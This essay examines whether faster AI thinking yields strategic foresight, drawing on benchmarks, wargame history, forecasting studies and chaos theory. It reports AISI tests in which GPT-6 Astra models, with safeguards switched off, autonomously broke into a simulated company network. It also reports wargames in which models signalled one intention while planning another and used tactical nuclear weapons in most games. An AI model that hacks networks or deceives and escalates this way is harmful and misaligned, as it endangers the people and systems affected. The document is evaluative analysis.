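In a related argument, Ord claimed that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought well. He also estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking takes 10,000 times as much of this training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) largely accepts the first claim and adds that the training lets models do tasks that no amount of thinking would have made possible before. It is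 sceptical of the estimate, which Ord read from a few points on an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis.

Epoch's other objection was that a given level of ability gets cheaper by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The comparison isn't exact, because o4-mini was on its high effort setting and GPT-5.2 on its low one. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a side still using the older model after eight months would have had to generate tokens almost nine times as fast to keep up.

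### From hours to weeks of programming

In 2024, extra time helped people much more than it helped AI agents. METR's RE-Bench tested both on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. The agents worked quickly, and with two hours for each problem, the best of them scored about four times as high as human experts. But the agents soon ran out of improvements. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

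Agents can now make use of much longer periods. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that makes the model 6 to 49 times as fast. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, a minor case involving dates. A model worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without help, at a cost of $2,600.

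The task suits a mind with plenty of time unusually well. The model can run the original program any number of times and compare the results with its own. It can also check its code against many of the test cases before it submits. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that a model can't pass by memorising the answers. Models may have seen the original programs in training, although they succeeded on some that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they had memorised. In RE-Bench, people and agents had to find the best result they could, with no finished example to copy, so part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from the kind of work.

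More time was still not enough for the hardest programs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Opus 4.7 had the highest benchmark score, 56 percent, and that every model failed on the most complex tasks. Later models may have done better, but these models already had budgets far above the $1 to $10 per task common in other programming tests.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

Two results from late 2026 look like victories for patient machine thought, but a better model may deserve more of the credit. The first is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network named Zero Energy without deliberately leaving a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber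 test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

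Both Astra models needed many hours, so time mattered. But Sol's failure doesn't prove that it lacked an essential ability. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. If Sol had a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt, it would need about 700 independent attempts for an even chance of success. If each took 42.6 hours, as GPT-6 Astra's typically did, a version of Sol running 100 times faster could make them all in about 12 days. But if Sol couldn't do one of the necessary steps at all, more attempts wouldn't help.

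Other tests suggest that Sol could do some of this work, but much less reliably. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Sol succeeded on 17 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 39 percent. Neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Such differences compound over a long attack. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time completes all ten 35 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right half the time completes them about once in a thousand tries. More time can close that gap if the model notices each failure and can retry the step.

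An earlier AISI test gave two models the same budget, up to 100 million tokens per run, for a simulated 32-step attack. The better model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. On Zero Energy, moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra helped about as much as running the older model 2.8 times faster.

### A proof on the third day

The second result is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. The proof shows that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

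*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how the company found the proof. Its research system ran several copies of a non-public Anthropic model and produced a complete proof on the third day. The proof assistant Lean checked every step.

Leading models on the fastest service work roughly 20 to 50 times as fast as a person. If the model worked at that speed, each copy did at most two to five months of human-equivalent work in three days. That is not much for a problem that had been open for about 17 years. A hundred copies together would have done 16 to 41 years of work, which might well exceed all the serious human effort on the problem. PSI doesn't say how many copies it used, so it is hard to infer the total amount of thinking from the three days.

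The proof also drew on ideas that PSI credits to Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer, and others. In August 2026, four researchers at Stanford University had proved the conjecture's prediction for one class of quantum algorithms. A fast mind that started in 2009 would have had to discover Lovett and Zhang's later ideas for itself. Giving the same system an older model and a month to work would better test how much the new model contributed.

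### Using the time to build a better mind

The minds of the dog and the tape loop stay the same however long they think, but a language model's extra thinking can help produce a more capable model. In iterated distillation and amplification, a model thinks for a long time about many problems, and its developer trains a new model on the best results. The new model learns to produce quickly what the old one could produce only slowly, and the process repeats with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved in much this way. Its search found better moves than its network would have picked without searching, and the network then learned to pick them.

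This is a practical version of indirect reach, and Ruiloba Portilla considers it a more serious threat to limits on training than longer thinking alone. Falling costs make it more feasible, though his data can't show whether developers already do it. The process works best when there is a way to identify good results. The rules of Go determine who won, but a model trained on its own unchecked war plans could learn to make the same mistakes faster. Training a leading model also takes weeks or months, so a planner facing a 24-hour ultimatum would need to have finished it beforehand.

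## How well has rehearsal predicted real conflicts?

Armed forces have rehearsed conflicts since the Prussian army took up wargames in the early nineteenth century. A fast planner could rehearse them thousands of times over. Peter Perla, an American wargame designer and analyst, defines a wargame as a model of warfare that uses no real forces and in which the players' decisions affect what happens next, so a computer simulation with no players doesn't count. In a typical political wargame, each team represents a government, reads an opening scenario and decides what to do. A control team judges the results, updates the scenario and asks for the next move.

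Experts disagree about whether wargames are supposed to predict anything. *Perla On Dupuy* (Woodford, 2018) reprints Peter Perla's memory of an argument with Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who built mathematical models of combat. Perla told him that "we can't even predict the outcome of a Super Bowl game", let alone a battle. When Dupuy asked what the point of wargames was, then, Perla gave his usual answer, that they produce insights, issues and questions. Perla has since said that he is no longer so dogmatic. *Peter Perla on Prediction* (The Dupuy Institute, 2019) quotes a test proposed by the game designer Jim Dunnigan, that a game meant to predict the future should first be able to predict the past. That is a sensible minimum, but a designer who knows how a battle ended can adjust the rules until the game ends the same way.

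A game can be useful for training even if it doesn't predict how a real conflict would go. But a planner who chooses the plan that did better in rehearsal is relying on a prediction of how the opponent would respond to each plan.

### The Pacific war

The US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, began experimenting with wargames in the late 1880s. Between the world wars, each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually about a war with Japan. Chester Nimitz, who studied there in 1922–23 and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, said in 1960 that nothing in the war had been a surprise "except the kamikaze tactics". Sea History (2020) notes that he was speaking at the college and playing to his audience. His claim was also exaggerated, because the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the Navy.

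The naval historian Norman Friedman provides better evidence than Nimitz's remark. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he writes that the 1933 Big Game led the Navy's chief to revise the plan for a Pacific war into the one it carried out in 1943–45. He also credits the games with teaching officers from other branches what aircraft could do, including Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist who later commanded carriers. Another Hoover Institution essay says that Navy leaders often dismissed the college's games, which had their greatest influence through the students who played them. The games therefore succeeded as training but only partly as prediction.

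Japan rehearsed the same war in the summer of 1941. Students at the Total War Research Institute, a government school for promising young officials and officers, acted as a cabinet and worked through a war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would lose and that the Soviet Union would eventually join the war against it. Hideki Tojo, then army minister, heard their report and dismissed it as a desk exercise. The students' forecast was good, but it didn't require much foresight about individual battles, since American industry was so much larger than Japan's. *The Blind Alley*, a blog essay by Friar Musings, argues that Japan's leaders already knew they couldn't win militarily, in which case a better rehearsal would have told them little.

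The best-known case of an overruled wargame came the next spring, when the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway. Two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, described the game in a post-war book. In it, American planes based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own planes were away. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking two carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, so that only one carrier sank, and later let that carrier return for the next stage of the game. In the real battle, Japan lost all four of the carriers it sent.

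Ugaki's ruling was less foolish than it sounds, because planes based on Midway scored no hits when they attacked the real carriers. Dive bombers from American carriers sank the Japanese ships. His mistake was to move on without asking what the fleet should do if an attack caught it at a bad moment. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes a wider habit among Japanese officers of using games to support plans their leaders already favoured.

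### Vietnam

The Pentagon ran ten wargames about Southeast Asia, called Sigma, between 1962 and 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The players included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) lists three teams of about 15 players each for the April 1964 game. One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and the third China.

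The American team kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and in game after game it failed. The war then became long and costly, and the American public turned against it. At the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion of the games, Jacob Ganz listed some close matches with what followed:

| Event | In the games | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Major US bombing campaign begins | Early spring 1965 | 2 March 1965 |
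| US Marines land at Da Nang | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
| US troops eventually sent | Over 500,000 | Over 500,000 |

The games' dates are less impressive than they look because some players were also planning the war and knew which steps were under discussion. The games also correctly predicted that North Vietnam would keep fighting under heavy bombing, which was harder to foresee.

One reason may be that the people playing the enemy knew something about it. Jacquelyn Schneider told the panel that some of them had commissioned or heard about a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study drew on about 145 interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and found the guerrillas highly motivated and cohesive. But RAND briefed the Pentagon on the study only after the Gulf of Tonkin clashes of August 1964, so it can't explain the result of the April game.

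The games may not have tested the main alternative. The historian Mark Moyar told the same panel that the games mostly examined gradual pressure, while the military chiefs wanted to hit North Vietnam hard at once. He thinks the heavy bombing of 1972, after which North Vietnam signed a peace agreement, supports the chiefs' view. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* reports that not bombing at all did better in the role-plays than limited or full-scale bombing.

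Some players changed their minds. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked his boss in 1964 why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the games were biased or useless. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached Johnson. The games may even have helped him put off a decision. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior official, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act.

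The 1965 game came too late to inform Johnson's decision to send more troops. It began on 26 July, after his main meetings on the question on 21 and 22 July, and he announced the decision on the 28th. The organisers had to cut their final briefing from several hours to 30 minutes. A fast planner could easily have had a result before Johnson's meetings. Speed would have made less difference to the 1964 games, because officials had those results months before the bombing began and rejected them.

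### Iraq

In June 1999, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, held an exercise called Desert Crossing about what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. According to the Hoover Institution archive, it was a three-day seminar in which more than 70 officials discussed a draft plan, so it was closer to a discussion than to a game with an active enemy.

The findings, summarised in *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), were that rival groups might compete for power, the country might split along religious or ethnic lines, and a transitional government could face "widespread bloodshed". Much of this happened after the 2003 invasion. The report also described a democratic government as unfeasible, which was too pessimistic, because Iraq has held contested elections since 2005.

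General Anthony Zinni, who led the exercise, had planned for 400,000 troops, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved only 160,000. Thomas Blanton, whose research institute obtained the exercise documents, told CBS News in *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that the documents suggested even 400,000 troops would have left a failed state. This part of the forecast can't be checked because a force that large was never sent.

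When war looked likely, Zinni called his old headquarters and told them to get out the Desert Crossing plan. He says they had never heard of it. Another general, Victor Renuart, remembers that planners considered its conclusions but rejected them because they required too large a force. Either way, the rehearsal had little effect on the invasion.

Millennium Challenge, a US exercise in the summer of 2002 that cost about $250 million, is famous for a result that the organisers overturned. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships. The organisers refloated the ships and later restricted what he could do, and he stepped down in protest. They had a reason to continue, since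 thousands of troops were still waiting to take part. But the restrictions made the later American victory poor evidence that the plan would work against an opponent who could act freely. No war followed to show whether Van Riper's attack would have succeeded.

### Which games do people remember?

Armed forces have run many wargames, and most are forgotten. The famous ones are remembered because they resembled later events. The Desert Crossing files became public after the war in Iraq had gone wrong, and they attracted attention for that reason. If planners ran 1,000 games and one in 50 matched later events by luck, historians would have 20 striking successes to write about. The famous cases show that rehearsal can anticipate important features of a war, but they can't show how often it does. Measuring that requires choosing the conflicts first and counting every forecast, including the wrong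 ones.

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested in New Zealand how well role-playing predicts real conflicts. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green disguised six real conflicts and asked people to choose the most likely outcome of each from a list. Some students used their own judgement. A group of 21 game theorists, who study the mathematics of strategic choice, used whatever approach they liked. Other students each read a description of one role and negotiated in character with the other players, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast. The role-players were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the students using their own judgement 28 percent.

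In one of the six conflicts, a drug company's board made a decision with no opponent present. When Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, left it out, the game theorists' accuracy fell to 28 percent, no better than chance. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had said they could predict. The combined results, in percentages of correct forecasts, were:

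| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
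| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

People don't expect this. Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, and their median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-playing.

Neither extra thinking time nor experience helped the game theorists. Those who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 34 percent of the time, and those who took longer were right 30 percent. The difference is too small to mean much, and the game theorists, like the chess players, chose how long to spend.

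### Imagining both sides

The role-players might have done better just because they considered the conflict from each side's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested this by asking people to imagine themselves in each party's position and then forecast the outcome. Students at a naval postgraduate school were right 31 percent of the time and younger students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. In the published version, Green and Armstrong (2011) recommend using role-playing groups rather than role thinking.

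This is a problem for a fast planner that intends to imagine both sides of a crisis by itself. One person imagining a negotiation tends to give both sides the same view of the situation, and may let them settle as soon as a sensible compromise appears. Real negotiators know different things, misread each other and get angry. William McCarty Little, who brought wargames to the Naval War College, thought their secret was "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room" (quoted in Brightman and Dewey, *The Art of Conversation*).

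Acting out a conflict can also produce a correct forecast that people don't believe. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played their competitors before a new market opened. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later said that the exercise had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

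The experiments used a small sample of eight or nine conflicts, only one of which was between countries. In that one, role-players were right in nine of ten attempts and game theorists in six of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants chose from lists of outcomes that researchers had mostly written after the conflicts ended, whereas a real planner has to think of the possibilities first. The game theorists apparently built no formal models, so the results reflect their judgement more than game theory. Armstrong's defence of the 2002 study against its reviewers was not independent, because he had run some of the experiments it used and had arranged for the journal to accept it.

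Some of the role-players' advantage may also come from the additional time and people rather than from interaction. Ten students who acted out the steel company's decision for an hour spent ten person-hours on it, while students who judged the same case alone took an average of 15 minutes. The role-thinking and game-theory results suggest that more solitary thought wouldn't have eliminated this advantage, though nobody in these studies thought about a conflict for weeks.

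A lone planner can also compare a conflict with similar past ones. In related work, Green found that experts who did this systematically were right 45 percent of the time. A fast mind could search far more history for comparisons than any of those experts did.

### Language models as players

A fast machine could run separate copies of itself as the opposing governments, give each copy only the information its government would have, and let them negotiate. This would follow the same format as Green's role-plays, but the copies would also have to behave like the people they represent.

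In 2024, Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues used a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The simulated team members also agreed too easily in their discussions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so a rehearsal like this would miss much of what depends on who is in charge.

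In 2026, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and sometimes signalled one intention while planning something else. They used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline.

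Real governments have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and have sometimes made concessions to end a crisis. Payne's scenarios may have been harsher than most of those crises, so the comparison is rough. But a planner that relied on these games would probably overestimate the risk of nuclear war and underestimate the chance of a deal. Payne thinks such simulations could be a powerful tool if researchers first calibrate them against how people behave.

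In a US Air Force trial in 2025, AI tools took about ten seconds to produce a set of courses of action, compared with about 16 minutes for human staff, but some of the AI's options weren't workable. The Air Force reported that in a later trial, 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of those made by people. "Viable" meant that assessors thought a plan could be carried out, and the trials didn't show whether it would defeat an enemy who reacted to it.

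The Air Force has also asked companies for wargaming software that runs up to 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 30-day campaign takes a little over four minutes. A thousand machines could run it a million times in three days.

### What do a million runs add?

A rehearsal can be wrong because it was run too few times, so luck has a large effect on the result (sampling error), or because it is unlike the real conflict (model error). More runs reduce only sampling error. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) warned that the results of a wargame "cannot be more accurate than the input data", however complex the calculation.

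Suppose an opponent has a 30 percent chance of backing down if it receives an ultimatum. The planner's simulation overestimates how much the opponent fears war, so in the simulation it backs down 60 percent of the time. If p is the chance in the simulation and n is the number of runs, the typical sampling error is:

sampling error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Runs | Where the planner's estimate will fall 95 percent of the time | Typical total error |
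|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 to 70% | 30.4 points |
| 10,000 | 59 to 61% | 30.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.9 to 60.1% | 30.0 points |

The extra runs make the estimate far more precise but hardly more accurate. If the planner should send the ultimatum only when the chance of success is above 50 percent, it has about a 3 percent chance of making the right decision by luck with 100 runs, and practically none with a million.

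Green's results show that taking a vote among people's forecasts, like taking one among a language model's attempts, helps only if the right answer is the most common one. The most common forecast from all the role-plays of each conflict was right in seven conflicts out of eight, compared with 62 percent accuracy for single role-plays. The most common forecast from the game theorists was right in only three out of eight. In the artists' protest, for example, only 5 percent of the students using their own judgement chose the right answer.

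Averaging several models can reduce model error if they are wrong in different ways. Suppose each model's estimate is typically off by 15 points. If the errors are unrelated, the average of ten models is typically off by only 4.7 points. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a mistake they all share, the average of ten is typically off by 11.1 points, and adding more models can't bring that below 10.6. Copies of one language model share nearly all their mistakes, and models from different companies probably share many, since they learn from much of the same text. Even a perfect model would leave some uncertainty, because some information is hidden and small events can have large effects.

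A million runs are more useful for finding rare events. An accident that happens once in 10,000 runs would appear about 100 times in a million, while a planner with 100 runs would almost certainly miss it. But extra runs can't produce events that the simulation doesn't allow. If the rules and players in the Big Games assumed that pilots wanted to come home, no number of games would have produced a kamikaze attack.

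The planner could also change the assumptions from run to run. Twenty yes-or-no assumptions, such as whether an ally will open its ports or whether the enemy's generals will obey orders, have just over a million combinations, so a million runs could try nearly all of them once. If the plan fails mainly when the ally keeps its ports closed, the planner can ask the ally about the ports, or look for a plan that doesn't need them, without having to trust the simulation's overall odds.

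## How far ahead can thought alone predict?

Even a simulation that copied the world's rules exactly would often predict the wrong outcome. Small errors in the starting conditions can grow until they ruin the forecast, and some important facts may have left no trace. An opponent may also choose at random, or may not have decided yet. Thinking faster does not remove these obstacles, though it can help a planner work around them.

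### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, two situations that start out almost identical soon become very different. Small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast is useful only up to a horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

T is how far ahead the forecast stays useful. δ is the error in the planner's knowledge of the starting situation, and Δ is the largest error the planner can tolerate. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm.

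Suppose a planner knows a storm's position to within 1 kilometre and needs to predict it to within 100 kilometres. If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is 0.46 per day and the forecast stays accurate enough for about 10 days. Data ten times more precise would extend that to 15 days, and data a hundred times more precise would extend it to 20. Reaching 30 days would require data 10,000 times more precise than the original. Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe these as logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

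Speed of thought doesn't appear in the formula. Extra thinking can reduce the starting error somewhat by extracting more information from the same measurements, but it can't make the instruments more precise. The planner also may not know its own prediction horizon, since *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that an algorithm can't, in general, compute how far ahead it can predict.

In a project for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson studied chaos as a possible limit on superintelligence. The project's best-known example, from *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), is a simplified pinball table with three round disks, which have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart. A small difference in where the ball hits a disk changes the direction of its bounce, and the gap between the possible paths widens on the way to the next disk. With these dimensions, each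 bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so a planner can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Heninger takes an atom's width as the best precision possible even in principle. Quantum mechanics may allow greater precision for an object as heavy as a pinball, but a starting error a million times smaller would let us predict fewer than nine more bounces. AI Impacts uses pinball to represent tasks too hard for any mind to do well. It contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe, which most people already play perfectly, and chess, where machines had plenty of room to improve on people.

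The opponent's brain may be chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but that nobody knows how much this affects a whole brain. They think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour impossible to predict. A planner might still predict how often people do something without knowing what one person will do next, much as a general can use rainfall records to help plan a campaign months ahead.

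### Why weather forecasts fail after about two weeks

According to the formula, good enough data would allow a forecast of any length. The atmosphere seems to be less predictable than that. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the reason, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969. Errors in forecasting a large storm double roughly every three days, errors about the clouds inside it double faster, and errors about the eddies inside the clouds double faster still.

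Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose a model can forecast storms seven days ahead, and its developers halve the width of the boxes. The model now captures smaller features, but if errors in those features grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

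Even an infinitely powerful computer could forecast the weather only two weeks ahead. Palmer notes that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit.

Experiments with weather models support a limit of about this length. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran groups of ten forecasts whose starting conditions differed by about the uncertainty in real measurements. After 10 to 12 days, the forecasts in a group had nothing useful in common. When the starting differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. They calculated that further improvements might add only hours or minutes. For features less than 200 kilometres across, the limit is under three days.

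The two-week limit is still in dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days. But making the adjustments required knowing the weather of the following weeks, which a real forecaster can't know. The same starting conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, so some of the adjustments probably made up for faults in GraphCast.

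AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors grow too slowly in these models, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The omission seems to improve forecasts of large weather systems. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while one that moves an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. The hourly version also had to make 24 times as many predictions in a row, so it had more chances to go wrong. Still, a fast planner shouldn't assume that simulating a war in finer detail will improve its forecast.

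### Facts that left no trace

A planner can't deduce a fact if everything it has seen would look the same whether the fact were true or false. During the Cuban missile crisis, American photographs showed Soviet rocket launchers that could fire either nuclear or conventional warheads. Nuclear warheads for them were already on the island, but the Americans didn't know that. A fast mind with the same photographs could have worked out that the warheads might be there and planned for them, but it couldn't have confirmed that they were there just by thinking.

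The best reply is that people extract far less from their data than is possible, which is the point of Yudkowsky's story of the flickering stars, *That Alien Message* (2008). He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if he is right, it would not yet know that general relativity was correct, because Newton's theory would fit the three frames just as well. The planner may need new observations to choose between the hypotheses that thinking supplies.

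A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* imagines that the medical literature puts the chance that spinach causes some condition at between 30 and 70 percent. In this example, a superintelligence that read every document and cross-checked medical records against grocery receipts might narrow the range to between 56 and 68 percent, but would need new measurements to go further. Another commenter objects that nobody knows where such limits lie, and that they may not matter, since a program can play Go better than any human without being able to predict who will win a game between two people.

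### Opponents who toss a coin

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the planner chooses heads with probability p. The planner's chance of winning is:

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

The answer is the same for every p, so no amount of thought gives the planner an advantage. Similarly, if a convoy's commander tosses a coin to choose between two routes, an enemy with one submarine will guess the right route half the time, however fast it thinks and however closely it studies the commander's character.

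People who try to act randomly without a coin usually fall into patterns that a patient planner could exploit, such as switching too often. If the commander takes the northern route 60 percent of the time, a submarine waiting there will find the convoy 60 percent of the time. With a second submarine, the planner could cover both routes and wouldn't need to predict which one the convoy will take.

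Speed can help after the opponent has chosen. The pinball commenter who raised the Go example also mentions a robot that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. It watches the opponent's hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape before a person can notice the delay, without predicting what the opponent will choose. A fast planner could do the same in a conflict only if it saw the move in time and had forces that could respond quickly enough.

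An opponent who hasn't decided yet is similarly hard to predict. A president's choice may depend on an argument that an adviser will make tomorrow but hasn't thought of yet. The planner can estimate how likely each choice is, but it can't discover a decision that hasn't been made. If the choice depends partly on the planner's next message, the planner may find it easier to influence the choice than to predict it.

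### How well do people and machines forecast?

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts gives a rough idea of how quickly accuracy declines as people forecast further ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. In later tournaments, the best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away. Their accuracy still declined for more distant events.

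Much of the improvement in forecasts as an event approaches comes from new information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Both became more accurate as the event approached, but in the final hours the markets were more accurate than the models because they incorporated breaking news faster.

AI forecasters caught up with skilled people during 2026. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. Rankings like these depend partly on luck and can change late in a contest. A person was still in second place on 20 August, according to the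 standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

Metaculus also compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
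| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, so the summer result was a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the best ten bots, so having more forecasters didn't make up for including weaker ones.

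Forecasting organizations disagree about whether AI models now match superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew its conclusion from the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed it, saying that language models hadn't matched superforecasters in the firm's client work, although the sample was small. *The Copier Line* points out that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

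The questions in these contests are mostly about the near future. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes questions that resolved within about five months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A tie on such questions is weak evidence about how well either side could predict the fifth year of a war.

### Does more reasoning improve a forecast?

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) is one of several tests that varied how much a model reasons about each question. It had GPT-5.4 forecast 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket at low, medium and high effort. A simple agent that searched the web and reasoned about what it found did much worse at low effort. A second agent, which broke each question into parts by a fixed procedure, stayed fairly accurate at all three settings, so a good method can replace some of the thinking.

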